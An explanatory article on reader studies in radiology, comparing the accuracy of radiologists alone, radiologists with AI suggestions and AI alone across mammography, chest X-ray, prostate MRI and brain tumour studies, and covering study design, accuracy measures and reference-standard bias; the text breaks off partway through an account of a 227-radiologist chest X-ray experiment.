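# Radiologists reading images with AI suggestions: what controlled studies show about combined accuracy

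## How does a reader study measure a radiologist's accuracy with AI?

Radiologists are doctors who diagnose disease from medical images, such as X-rays, mammograms (X-rays of the breast), computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). Since the late 1990s, some have worked with software that analyzes the same images. The early programs, known as computer-aided detection (CAD), marked suspicious spots on mammograms. Newer programs are mostly neural networks trained on large collections of labelled images, and on some tasks they are now more accurate than the radiologists who use them. The radiologist still usually makes the final decision, so the accuracy that matters to the patient is that of the radiologist and the software together. Researchers mostly measure this with an experiment called a reader study.

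In a reader study, clinicians (the readers) interpret a fixed set of images with and without the AI's output, and researchers compare the readers' answers with correct answers settled in advance. In *AI in breast imaging*, Lu, Tan and colleagues found 47 such studies for breast imaging alone. Many reader studies report that AI helps radiologists, but in several of them the radiologist with AI is still less accurate than the AI alone.

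### What the radiologist decides and what the AI returns

In breast screening, the radiologist decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. In lung screening, the radiologist judges how suspicious a nodule looks and what should happen next. To score these decisions, researchers usually ask the radiologist for a yes or no, a category on a clinical scale, or a suspicion rating, for example from 0 to 100.

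The AI's output varies between studies. Zhao, Packer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, reviewed 34 reader studies of cancer on chest X-ray, CT and MRI. In 15 of them the readers saw marked regions or heat maps with probability values, in 11 they saw only a probability of cancer, and in a few they saw only a yes or no. The system in *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening* circles up to three regions on a CT scan and labels each region and the whole case with a category of suspicion in words.

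Newer systems draft reports. In *From Bench to Bedside* (2025), junior radiologists edited chest X-ray reports that a model had drafted. Their reports averaged a quality score of 4.37, compared with 4.11 for reports that other junior radiologists wrote unaided. Quality scores are hard to compare with measures of accuracy because a well-written report can still miss a tumour.

### One reading with the AI and one without

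Radiologists differ in skill and images differ in difficulty, so a result from one reader or a few images may not apply to others. Studies therefore usually have many readers interpret many cases. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews detection software before it goes on sale, recommends this design in its guidance for manufacturers, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022). In the fullest version, every reader interprets every case both with and without AI.

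A radiologist who reads the same case twice, once with AI and once without, may remember what the AI marked. In a crossover design, readers therefore read half the cases with AI and half without, then switch the two halves after a "washout" period. The FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions. *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software*, on prostate MRI, used this design. Each of its 16 radiologists read 15 cases with AI and 15 without, then swapped the two groups four weeks later. Because both conditions occur in both sessions, any effect of the session itself cancels out.

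In *Validation of a Deep Learning Model for Detecting Chest Pathologies*, all three readers read the images without AI first and with it a month later. Because they all used the same order, any improvement from having seen the images before was counted as a benefit of the AI.

The crossover design suits software that a radiologist consults from the start. When the radiologist is meant to form an opinion first, researchers use a sequential design, in which the reader commits to an answer, sees the AI's output and may then revise. The six radiologists in *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* did this twice for every chest X-ray, a month apart, with two differently tuned versions of the software. The answers before and after the AI's output come from the same person minutes apart, so little besides the AI can differ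 between them. But the second answer also benefits from a second look, and the FDA warns that readers who know help is coming may be less thorough in identifying disease the first time. It suggests withholding the AI's output on a random share of cases and not telling readers which ones until they have given their first answer.

In practice, studies are less strict than the guidance. Among those that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, the median number of readers was five or six. One study left only two to six hours between readings, and four did not report how they accounted for readers remembering the images. The reviewers had some or high concern about bias in 17 of the 34 studies, mainly because of the order of the readings.

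Test sets also contain a far higher proportion of diseased cases than radiologists see in a clinic. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* covers a randomised screening trial that found 5.1 cancers per 1,000 without AI and 6.1 with it. At such rates, collecting 50 cancers would take roughly 10,000 mammograms, and each reader would have to read them all twice. Researchers therefore add diseased cases. In the studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, an average of about 49% of the cases in a set had cancer. Readers who sense this may call disease more readily than they would at work.

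### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

Suppose a test set holds 100 mammograms, 40 with cancer and 60 without. The figures below are invented.

| | Cancers called positive (of 40) | Healthy cases called negative (of 60) | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC | Correct (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided reader | 28 | 48 | 70% | 80% | 0.750 | 76 |
| Assisted reader | 30 | 51 | 75% | 85% | 0.800 | 81 |
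| AI alone | 34 | 54 | 85% | 90% | 0.875 | 88 |
| Statistical combination | 36 | 57 | 90% | 95% | 0.925 | 93 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the reader calls positive, which was 28 of 40 for the unaided reader. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader calls negative, which was 48 of 60. A reader can easily raise one by letting the other fall. For example, a radiologist who recalled every woman would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. A rise in sensitivity alone may therefore mean only that the AI made readers more willing to call a case cancer.

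The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) measures a reader's accuracy across all cut-offs instead of at a single one. Readers rate their suspicion of disease in each case on a scale. The researchers then calculate sensitivity and specificity at every possible cut-off, plot the results as a curve and measure the area beneath it. That area equals the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case has a higher rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

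When readers answer only yes or no, the area under the ROC curve (AUC) can be calculated by hand. With 40 cancers and 60 healthy cases, there are 40 × 60 = 2,400 ways to pair a cancer with a healthy case. The unaided reader called 28 of the cancers and 48 of the healthy cases correctly, and so ranked 28 × 48 = 1,344 pairs correctly. In another 912 pairs, the reader gave both cases the same answer, and each tie counts as half. The AUC is therefore (1,344 + 456) / 2,400 = 0.75. Finer ratings produce fewer ties, so the AUC reflects more of what the reader saw.

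The first two rows show that with AI, the reader found two more cancers and cleared three more healthy women. A paper reporting only those rows could truthfully say that AI raised sensitivity, specificity and AUC. The third row shows that the AI alone would have found four more cancers than the assisted reader and cleared three more healthy women. The AI alone was correct in 12 more cases out of 100 than the unaided reader, and assistance reduced that gap by five.

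In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), 11 radiologists had an average accuracy of 0.698 unaided and 0.743 with a model's support, still below the model's own accuracy of 0.824. Eight of the 11 improved with support.

### The comparisons a full study needs

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses "augmentation" to mean that the human with AI beats the human alone, and "synergy" to mean that the pair beats both the human alone and the AI alone. Augmentation is easy to achieve when the AI is better than the human. As *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out, people could achieve it by following the AI's advice every time, which leaves open why a human should be involved, other than for legal or ethical reasons.

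To test for synergy, a study has to report the AI's own accuracy on the same cases, which researchers often leave out. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, counts 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, but only 36 of them also gave results for the AI alone. In studies designed to validate an algorithm, the missing results can instead be those for readers, with or without AI. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* pools 29 results for AI alone, seven for unaided readers and only three for readers with AI.

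The last row of the invented table uses a formula, such as a weighted average, to combine the reader's unaided rating with the AI's score. If the combined score beats the AI alone, as in the table, then the radiologist's reading contained something the AI had missed, and the assisted reader's shortfall comes from how the reader combined the two. If no reasonable formula beats the AI, the reader probably had little to add on those images. Without this comparison, the two explanations are hard to tell apart. *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* reports a similar comparison, in which the model reached 0.841 with support from the radiologists. That hints at some extra information in their readings, but the gain is small compared with the uncertainty in the model's own score, which had a 95% confidence interval of 0.774 to 0.874.

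### Who settles the right answer

The measurements so far depend on knowing which 40 women have cancer. Researchers call the answer they treat as correct the reference standard, and its source can bias the comparison in favor of the radiologist or the AI.

Biopsy, in which a pathologist examines tissue, is the most direct evidence of cancer. But patients mostly have biopsies because something looked suspicious, often to a radiologist. A test set that takes its cancers only from biopsies done after patients were recalled for more tests will therefore contain few that radiologists overlook. Researchers can also favour cancers that radiologists missed. One set of oesophageal scans in the review by Zhao and colleagues had 52 cancers, all of which the hospital's radiologists had at first missed.

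Researchers find some of the overlooked cases by waiting to see who develops cancer, and the length of the wait greatly affects the results. Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, compared three AI systems with the original radiologists on Swedish screening images. The radiologists' sensitivity was 93% when only cancers diagnosed within 12 months were counted. For the same readings, it was 73% at 24 months, 54% at 36 months and 33% at 48 months. After a short wait, most of the cancers counted are ones the radiologists had just found, so the method favors them. The radiologists outperformed all three systems at 12 and 24 months, but the systems matched them at 36 months.

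*Comparing Prognostic Factors of Cancers Identified by Artificial Intelligence* describes a similar effect in British data. The AI's sensitivity relative to the first human reader ranged from −1.4% to 0.8% across sites over the whole period, and from 2.5% to 7.6% in years with more complete records of cancers found between screenings. Long follow-up also has a drawback, since some of the later cancers may not have existed when the woman had her mammogram.

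Researchers also have to decide how to count cancers that are present but not visible on the image. In *Evaluation of the Applicability of an Overseas-Trained Artificial Intelligence System*, a Japanese mammography study, two radiologists graded such images as negative, so the AI was not penalized for missing those cancers. This is a fair test of image reading, but the resulting sensitivity overstates the share of patients' cancers that the AI would detect.

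Many findings on a chest X-ray can't be checked against a biopsy, so researchers rely on the original radiology reports or on a panel of experts, as in an experiment with 227 radiologists. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* reports that readers of chest X-rays agree poorly with one another, which makes a panel's majority opinion uncertain. Grading against a panel also favours anyone who reads images as its members do, such as a colleague with the same training or an AI that learned from similar labels. In an extreme case, a veterinary study counted the AI's own output toward the consensus used to grade it, according to the commentary *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*.

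*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) describes a crossover experiment in which the same decisions were scored against two reference standards. The readers were 51 Hungarian high-school students with no medical training, so the results are relevant to scoring methods but hardly at all to radiologists' skill. The students judged 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis with and without AI, 28 days apart and in random order. In the AI condition, they gave an initial diagnosis, saw the AI's answer, a confidence figure and a heat map, and then gave a final diagnosis. The AI was trained on labels from the public repository that supplied the images, and the researchers chose the 50 X-rays so that the AI agreed with those labels on 35.

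A radiologist and two radiology residents then graded the images again, without seeing the labels or the AI's answers. After discussion, they graded 23 of the 50 as doubtful, between healthy and diseased. The main analysis excluded these and kept the other 27, of which 21 showed disease and six did not. A reader who called every knee diseased would be right 77.8% of the time, so balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is a more reliable measure than plain accuracy.

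| | Accuracy, repository labels (50 images) | Accuracy, panel grades (27 images) | Balanced accuracy, panel grades (27 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students without AI | 60.4% | 78.4% | 76.4% |
| Students with AI | 65.3% | 80.8% | 81.0% |
| AI alone | 70.0% | 77.8% | 85.7% |

The AI clearly helped when answers were scored against the repository's labels (p = 0.002, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce such a gain). The gain was about half as large against the panel's grades, and chance could account for it in the main analysis (p = 0.178). Students using AI scored lower than the AI alone against the repository's labels but higher against the panel's grades. On balanced accuracy they again scored lower than the AI, which cleared all six healthy knees (100%) and found 15 of the 21 diseased ones (71.4%), for an average of 85.7%.

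Most of the original gain came from the 23 doubtful images. According to the repository's labels, seeing the AI's output turned 116 wrong answers right and 26 right answers wrong on those images. On the other 27 images, it turned 68 wrong answers right and 33 right answers wrong. Dropping the doubtful images mattered more than changing the labels, because chance could explain the gain on the remaining 27 even with the repository's labels.

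These results don't prove the repository wrong. The panel's members agreed only slightly before their discussion (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), and they graded more severely on average than the repository had. Baltay and colleagues can defend the claim that the same decisions scored differently under the two expert standards. The number and type of the students' mistakes also depended on how the researchers counted doubtful knees. When they counted these knees as healthy, students went along with a wrong AI answer 354 times, and 247 of those errors were false alarms. When they counted them as diseased, students did so 533 times, and all of those errors were missed cases of disease.

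## Are radiologists with AI more accurate than without it, and than the AI alone?

Radiologists are usually more accurate with AI than without it. When the AI is more accurate than unaided radiologists, radiologists who use it are usually still less accurate than the AI alone. Experiments outside medicine show the same two patterns. These experiments far outnumber the radiology studies that measure the accuracy of the radiologist alone, the AI alone and the two together.

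### What 106 experiments found

The meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), which defined "augmentation" and "synergy", pools experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To qualify, a paper had to describe an original experiment in which people and an AI system worked on a task together, and report how well the people alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. It also had to give the number of participants and the spread of their scores, or enough information to work them out. Of the 5,126 papers found, 74 qualified. They describe 106 experiments and yield 370 comparisons, because many experiments tested several versions of the AI or scored people in several ways.

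The experiments measured performance in different units, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result into an effect size called Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average), with a small correction for experiments with few participants. Suppose unaided readers average 70% correct, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If they average 76.4% with AI and the spread stays the same, g is 0.64. If the standard deviation were only 5 points, a rise of 3.2 points would give the same g, so an effect size can't be read as percentage points. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

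People with AI outperformed people alone by a g of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). They did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, with a g of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). The first figure is probably somewhat too high. Less precise experiments tended to report larger gains over humans alone, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The second figure showed no sign of this bias.

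The −0.23 figure compares the pair with whichever partner was stronger, which was sometimes the human. Compared with the AI alone, the pair did better by 0.30, but the interval runs from −0.03 to 0.62. The −0.23 average combines two opposite results. In the 249 of 370 comparisons where the AI was stronger, the pair did worse than the AI by 0.54. In the other 121, where the human was stronger, the pair did better than both partners by 0.46.

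In more than 95% of these systems, the human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Where the AI gave a complete answer and outperformed the human, copying it every time would have given a g of zero. The loss of 0.54 is therefore roughly the net effect of people departing from the AI's answer.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who gave people three tasks with the same interface and an equally accurate AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which scored 73% by itself. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which again scored 73% by itself.

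Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. A simpler explanation also fits the two results, which is that people who are good at a task have more knowledge to add to the AI's. People who are good at recognising birds have such knowledge, but someone who is right 55% of the time about hotel reviews knows little that could improve on an AI that is right 73% of the time, however well they judge when to trust it.

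Radiology is only a small part of this evidence. The meta-analysis has no separate category for it, and 164 of the 370 comparisons used crowdworkers (people paid to do short tasks online). The medical experiments it cites include choosing antidepressants and diagnosing skin cancer. A partly overlapping set of 164 comparisons used images, including those of birds. On image tasks, humans with AI beat humans alone by 0.84 and did about as well as the stronger of the two alone (a difference of 0.07, interval −0.22 to 0.36). So the average loss of 0.23 may not apply to radiologists. The separate results for cases where the human was stronger and cases where the AI was stronger are a better guide to what to expect from them.

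### Later evidence on the same question

The average result for people with AI, compared with the better of the person or the AI alone, improved from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to 0.11 for those from the first half of 2023. More recent evidence gives little reason to think that the shortfall was disappearing on its own. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Their October 2026 update covers 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35.

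The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The researchers also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the agents may have made errors that nobody caught. Still, two sets of experiments that barely overlap found effects in the same direction.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, object that most of these experiments gave people no chance to learn. They re-examined the 74 papers from 2024 and found that participants were told the correct answer after each case in only 10 of them. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. The person and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone by 0.17 in comparisons without feedback, and better by 0.12 in those with feedback, although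 neither figure is clearly different from zero.

The contrast was larger when the AI also explained its answers. The pair then gained 0.30 with feedback and lost 0.31 without it. Only 24 effect sizes combined explanations with feedback, and no experiment deliberately varied feedback, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. The objection still matters for radiology because a radiologist who never learns which answers were right can't discover where the AI tends to fail.

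### Eleven radiologists and a brain tumour model

Patients having an MRI scan for a brain tumour often receive an injection of gadolinium, a contrast agent that makes some tumours light up, or "enhance". Doctors sometimes prefer to avoid it, for example when a patient is allergic, has poor kidney function or needs many scans. *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* therefore tested 11 consultant radiologists, working across six large London hospitals, on the unusual task of predicting from scans made without gadolinium whether any tumour would enhance with it.

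A neural network trained on the scans of 9,980 other patients made the same prediction. Each radiologist read 100 cases alone, then read them again within the same week with the model's prediction on screen. Half of the cases enhanced. The radiologists never saw the contrast images, so they could not use them to learn where the model went wrong.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | AUC |
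|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 0.798 | 0.515 | 0.698 | 0.729 |
| Radiologist with the model's prediction | 0.893 | 0.567 | 0.743 | 0.837 |
| Model alone | 0.920 | 0.727 | 0.824 | 0.908 |
| Model with the radiologist's input | 0.910 | 0.779 | 0.841 | 0.914 |

With the model's help, the radiologists found almost as many enhancing tumours as the model did. Most of the remaining gap was in specificity, as the radiologists still predicted enhancement in 43% of the scans that had none, compared with 27% for the model alone. In a clinic, each of those errors could lead to an unnecessary injection.

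The radiologists' balanced accuracy differs from the average of the sensitivity and specificity columns, which is 0.656 without the model and 0.730 with it, probably because the paper used a different statistical method for sensitivity and specificity than for accuracy. By either calculation, the radiologists improved with the model but remained much less accurate than the model alone.

The order of the readings matters more, because everyone read the cases unaided first and then with AI within days, well short of the gap the FDA recommends. Seeing the cases a second time may account for some of the improvement in accuracy, and for some of the drop in reading time from 46 seconds per case to 31. But a second look could only help the assisted readings, so it can't explain why they were less accurate than the model alone.

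The task also favoured the model. Radiologists normally decide whether a tumour enhances by looking at the contrast images, and the paper compares predicting enhancement without those images to a gamble. The correct answers came partly from segmentation software that had access to the full set of scans, and the model had trained on similar labels. The gap may well be wider on this task than on one radiologists do every day.

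The fourth row of the table shows the results of a formula that combined the model's prediction with the radiologist's yes-or-no answer and stated confidence. The formula could restrict the radiologist's influence to cases where the model was unsure. The researchers chose its weights on one part of the data and tested them on another, which guards against a formula that works only on the cases used to build it. Adding the radiologists' input raised the model's specificity from 0.727 to 0.779 and lowered its sensitivity by one point.

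The small overall gain is surprising because these radiologists, working alone, gave a false alarm on nearly half of the scans without enhancement, yet their answers helped the model avoid false alarms. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports the same effect for written case descriptions. Combined diagnoses from people and AI were more accurate than those from either alone because the two made different kinds of error.

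### Mammograms and chest X-rays

The same ordering appeared in two earlier studies of more routine work. In *Changes in cancer detection and false-positive recall in mammography using artificial intelligence* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2020), 14 radiologists read 320 mammograms. Their average AUC rose from 0.810 to 0.881 with AI, and the AI alone reached 0.940. In *Effect of a comprehensive deep-learning model on the accuracy of chest x-ray interpretation by radiologists* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021), 20 radiologists looked for 127 findings on 2,568 chest X-rays. Their average AUC rose from 0.713 to 0.808 with AI, and the AI alone reached 0.957.

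AUC gaps this wide may overstate the AI's advantage. Software usually scores each image on a fine scale, while radiologists often choose between a few levels of suspicion. They therefore give more images the same score, which usually lowers their AUC. This affects the comparison between assisted and unaided readings much less, because the same people use the same scale for both.

A Korean study by Lee and colleagues (2022), summarised in *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, tested five breast radiologists and five general radiologists on the same 200 mammograms. With AI, the breast radiologists' AUC rose from 0.813 to 0.884 and the general radiologists' from 0.684 to 0.833. The AI alone scored 0.915, higher than either group with its help. The general radiologists with AI did slightly better than the breast radiologists without it. Sensitivity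 rose from 74.6% to 88.6% among the breast radiologists and from 52.1% to 79.4% among the general radiologists. Specificity barely changed in either group, so the improvement did not come only from a greater willingness to call cancer.

Goh, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, found smaller gains in Singapore. Seventeen radiologists read 500 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, first without AI and then, after a month's break, with it. With AI, the AUC rose from 0.84 to 0.86 for junior residents and from 0.85 to 0.88 for senior residents, but chance could explain either change. The AI alone had an AUC of 0.93. The paper's results section gives slightly different figures for the residents, also all below 0.93.

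Sensitivity rose more clearly, from 56.9% to 61.6% among junior residents and from 55.4% to 64.1% among senior residents. Consultants scored 0.90 without AI, and the difference between their score and the software's could be due to chance. Whether a study finds that AI outperforms radiologists on mammograms therefore depends partly on which radiologists take part.

Not every study finds that AI helps. In the largest chest X-ray experiment of this kind, 227 radiologists did not become more accurate on average when they saw predictions from a more accurate AI. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) reanalyses the data from that experiment.

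### Prostate MRI

*AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images* has one of the largest groups of readers of any study comparing readers alone, readers with AI, and AI alone. Its 61 readers, 34 of them experts, assessed scans with and without AI. Their AUC rose from 0.882 to 0.916 with AI, a gain of 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 4.9). The AI alone scored 0.947, so assistance closed about half of the gap between the readers and the software.

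Smaller prostate studies have had mixed results on whether AI helps. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Biparametric MRI for Detecting Prostate Cancer*, three radiologists read the scans of 105 men, and AI raised their AUC for detecting any cancer by 0.07. *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* found almost no change for cancers serious enough to need attention. The readers' AUC was 0.86 without AI and 0.87 with it, and the experts' AUC went from 0.90 to 0.89. The interval around the unaided AUC runs from 0.73 to 0.96, so a gain as large as the one among the 61 readers could easily have gone undetected.

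Larger prostate studies often don't test radiologists using AI. *Modern integrative prostate cancer diagnostics* describes an international comparison on 1,000 examinations in which the best AI had an AUC of 0.91 and the radiologists 0.86. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) describes a newer study, SCARLET-1, in which researchers trained a system on 18,471 scans and tested it against radiologists without AI on three separate groups of men.

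The system's AUC ranged from 0.84 to 0.89 across the three groups. In two of them, its assessments matched the diagnoses from standard care about 15 percentage points more often than those of the unaided radiologists. The researchers still concluded that AI was comparable to standard readings, not better.

The AI's results changed with the setting. At a cut-off chosen for high specificity, it found about 26% more high-grade cancers in a Swedish screening group but more than doubled the number of unnecessary biopsies. In another screening group, the same system reduced unnecessary biopsies by more than 19% while finding a similar number of significant cancers. The study didn't test radiologists using the system, so we can't determine from it whether they would have kept the AI's advantages or avoided its extra biopsies.

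The accuracy of the AI alone also varies a good deal in mammography. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports an average AUC of about 0.89, with a range of 0.73 to 0.96 expected for a new study. An AI at the top of that range would outscore every group of readers described here, while one at the bottom would do worse than the unaided breast specialists in Lee's study. A hospital that wants to know whether its radiologists improve on its software would have to test both on its own patients.

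### When the assisted reader beats the AI

Some radiologists using AI are more accurate than the AI alone. In *A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), six radiologists graded mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The study measured accuracy with macro-F1, which averages a reader's scores across the grades so that rare grades count as much as common ones. The score for each grade combines the share of that grade's cases the reader identified with the share of the reader's calls of that grade that were right. The AI alone scored 52.9%. With its help, senior radiologists improved from 51.1% to 55.0%, and mid-level radiologists from 46.1% to 56.4%.

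The senior radiologists' result fits the pattern in the meta-analysis, since they started less than two points behind the AI. The mid-level radiologists started almost seven points behind and still overtook it, so being evenly matched can't be the whole explanation.

The type of task may have helped. An AI with a score of 53% leaves many errors for a reader to correct, and a grading scale gives the reader and the AI more ways to be wrong on different cases. In the 2024 meta-analysis, the average effect of combining human and AI, compared with the better of the two alone, was 0.11 for tasks with several categories, though the interval included zero, and −0.53 for yes-or-no tasks.

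Measuring accuracy against BI-RADS grades may also favour human readers, because a grade is a radiologist's judgment about an image, unlike a biopsy result. The study also had only six readers, spread over three levels of experience. The mid-level readers scored higher than the seniors when both had AI, which suggests that one or two individuals may have moved the averages.

In *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, AI help raised three radiologists' specificity but not their sensitivity. They read abdominal X-rays of children for intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next. Their specificity rose from 77.1% to 93.0% with AI, compared with 81.7% for the AI alone. Their sensitivity was 49.7% without AI and 47.6% with it, so they missed about half of the affected children either way. The AI alone had a sensitivity of 81.7%.

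With sensitivity and specificity weighted equally, the radiologists averaged 63.4% without AI and 70.3% with it, while the AI alone averaged 81.7%. Most of the rise in specificity came from one radiologist, whose specificity without AI was 55%. A doctor worried mainly about sending healthy children for more tests might prefer the assisted radiologists, while one worried about missing a dangerous condition would prefer the AI.

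*A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) uses a model instead of an experiment. From real scores by mammography software and a radiologist of middling accuracy in a group of 12, it calculates what would happen if the AI decided some cases and the radiologist decided others. When the AI was much more accurate than the radiologist, every such arrangement did better than the radiologist alone, but none did better than the AI alone. When the two were closely matched, some arrangements did better than either alone.

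These results suggest that a radiologist using AI can be more accurate than the AI alone if the radiologist corrects some of the AI's mistakes and doesn't cancel that gain by overruling too many of its correct answers. This becomes harder as the AI's accuracy advantage over the radiologist grows, because there are fewer mistakes to correct and the radiologist is more likely to be wrong when overruling the AI.

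### The three-way comparisons side by side

The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between the unaided reader and the AI closed when the reader used the AI. A reader who copied the AI every time would score 100%. The percentages are rounded to the nearest 5% and only roughly comparable, because the studies used different measures. Even within the brain tumour study, the figure is about 35% on balanced accuracy and 60% on AUC.

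| Study | Readers | Measure | Unaided | Assisted | AI alone | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, mammography | 14 | AUC | 0.810 | 0.881 | 0.940 | 55% |
| Seah and colleagues, chest X-ray | 20 | AUC | 0.713 | 0.808 | 0.957 | 40% |
| Lee and colleagues, mammography, breast specialists | 5 | AUC | 0.813 | 0.884 | 0.915 | 70% |
| Lee and colleagues, mammography, general radiologists | 5 | AUC | 0.684 | 0.833 | 0.915 | 65% |
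| Goh and colleagues, mammography, junior residents | 9 | AUC | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 20% |
| Goh and colleagues, mammography, senior residents | 4 | AUC | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 40% |
| *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images* | 61 | AUC | 0.882 | 0.916 | 0.947 | 50% |
| *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* | 11 | Balanced accuracy | 0.698 | 0.743 | 0.824 | 35% |
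| *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* | 3 | Balanced accuracy | 0.634 | 0.703 | 0.817 | 40% |
| *A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation*, mid-level radiologists | 6 in all | Macro-F1 | 0.461 | 0.564 | 0.529 | Overtook the AI |
| *A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation*, senior radiologists | 6 in all | Macro-F1 | 0.511 | 0.550 | 0.529 | Overtook the AI |

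## What happened when 227 radiologists were shown AI predictions for chest X-rays?

Seeing predictions from more accurate software usually brings radiologists part of the way to the software's accuracy, but in one large chest X-ray experiment it did not improve their accuracy on average. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave 227 professional radiologists predictions from an AI that outperformed most of them. The paper first came out in July 2023 and was last revised in August 2026.

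Three of the four researchers are economists. They asked whether AI helps radiologists, whether radiologists have useful information that the AI lacks, and whether radiologists combine that information well with the AI's predictions. They therefore independently varied whether radiologists saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history.

### Four conditions and three designs

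Each radiologist read cases under four conditions: the X-ray alone, with AI predictions, with the clinical history, and with both. The history contained the treating doctor's note, vital signs and laboratory results. Some notes listed symptoms and suspected diseases, while others gave a single word, such as "Trauma".

The AI's predictions were based only on the X-ray. A pale patch in the lung can be fluid, pus or blood, and the image may not show which. Pneumonia is the likely cause if the patient has a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely if there is no cough.

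The researchers ran the experiment in three ways, because each way of comparing readings has a different weakness.

| Design | Radiologists | Patients per radiologist | Readings of each patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 | One, with 15 patients under each condition |
| 2 | 33 | 60 | Four, one under each condition, at least two weeks apart |
| 3 | 35 | 50 | Two, first without AI and then with it |

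In design 1, radiologists couldn't remember a case from an earlier reading, but the researchers couldn't compare a radiologist's answers on the same patient with and without AI. Designs 2 and 3 allow that comparison, but radiologists might remember cases in design 2, and a second look might itself change their answers in design 3. The three designs produced 20,960 readings, which are public as the Collab-CXR dataset.

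The radiologists in designs 1 and 3 came from teleradiology companies, which read images remotely for hospitals. Those in design 2 worked for VinMec, a Vietnamese healthcare group. Only about 14% of the participants lived in the United States, but all routinely diagnosed US patients. About 60% had used AI tools for radiology before.

### The cases, the AI and the correct answers

The X-rays came from 324 past patients at Stanford University's hospitals. The AI was CheXpert, a neural network that Stanford researchers published in 2019 after training it on 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. None of the 324 cases were in its training data. It gave a probability that each finding on a list was present.

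Before starting, the radiologists read how the AI worked and how accurate it had been in earlier research. They also watched a video, looked at 50 example X-rays with the AI's predictions, and had to answer questions correctly. In a survey at the end, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate and 13% thought it unlikely to help in practice, so widespread distrust probably doesn't explain the results.

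For each finding, the radiologists moved a slider to give the probability that it was present. Unless they had ruled the finding out, they also said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. In designs 1 and 3, the researchers offered a randomly chosen group of radiologists a chance to win $120. The closer their probabilities came to the reference standard, the better their chance.

Five chest radiologists from Mount Sinai, a New York hospital, supplied that standard. Each had at least ten years of experience and read every case with its clinical history. The researchers averaged their five probabilities for each finding and counted it as present if the average exceeded 50%.

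The main results concern two broad findings. Airspace opacity is a pale area in the lung, which should look dark because it holds air. Cardiomediastinal abnormality covers problems with the heart and the central part of the chest. By the experts' standard, each was present in roughly 15% of cases.

### The average results

The AI's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined the AI's prediction with the report a radiologist made using the clinical history but not the AI reached 0.88, which would beat 86% of the radiologists. The radiologists' reports evidently added some information to the AI's predictions, but not much.

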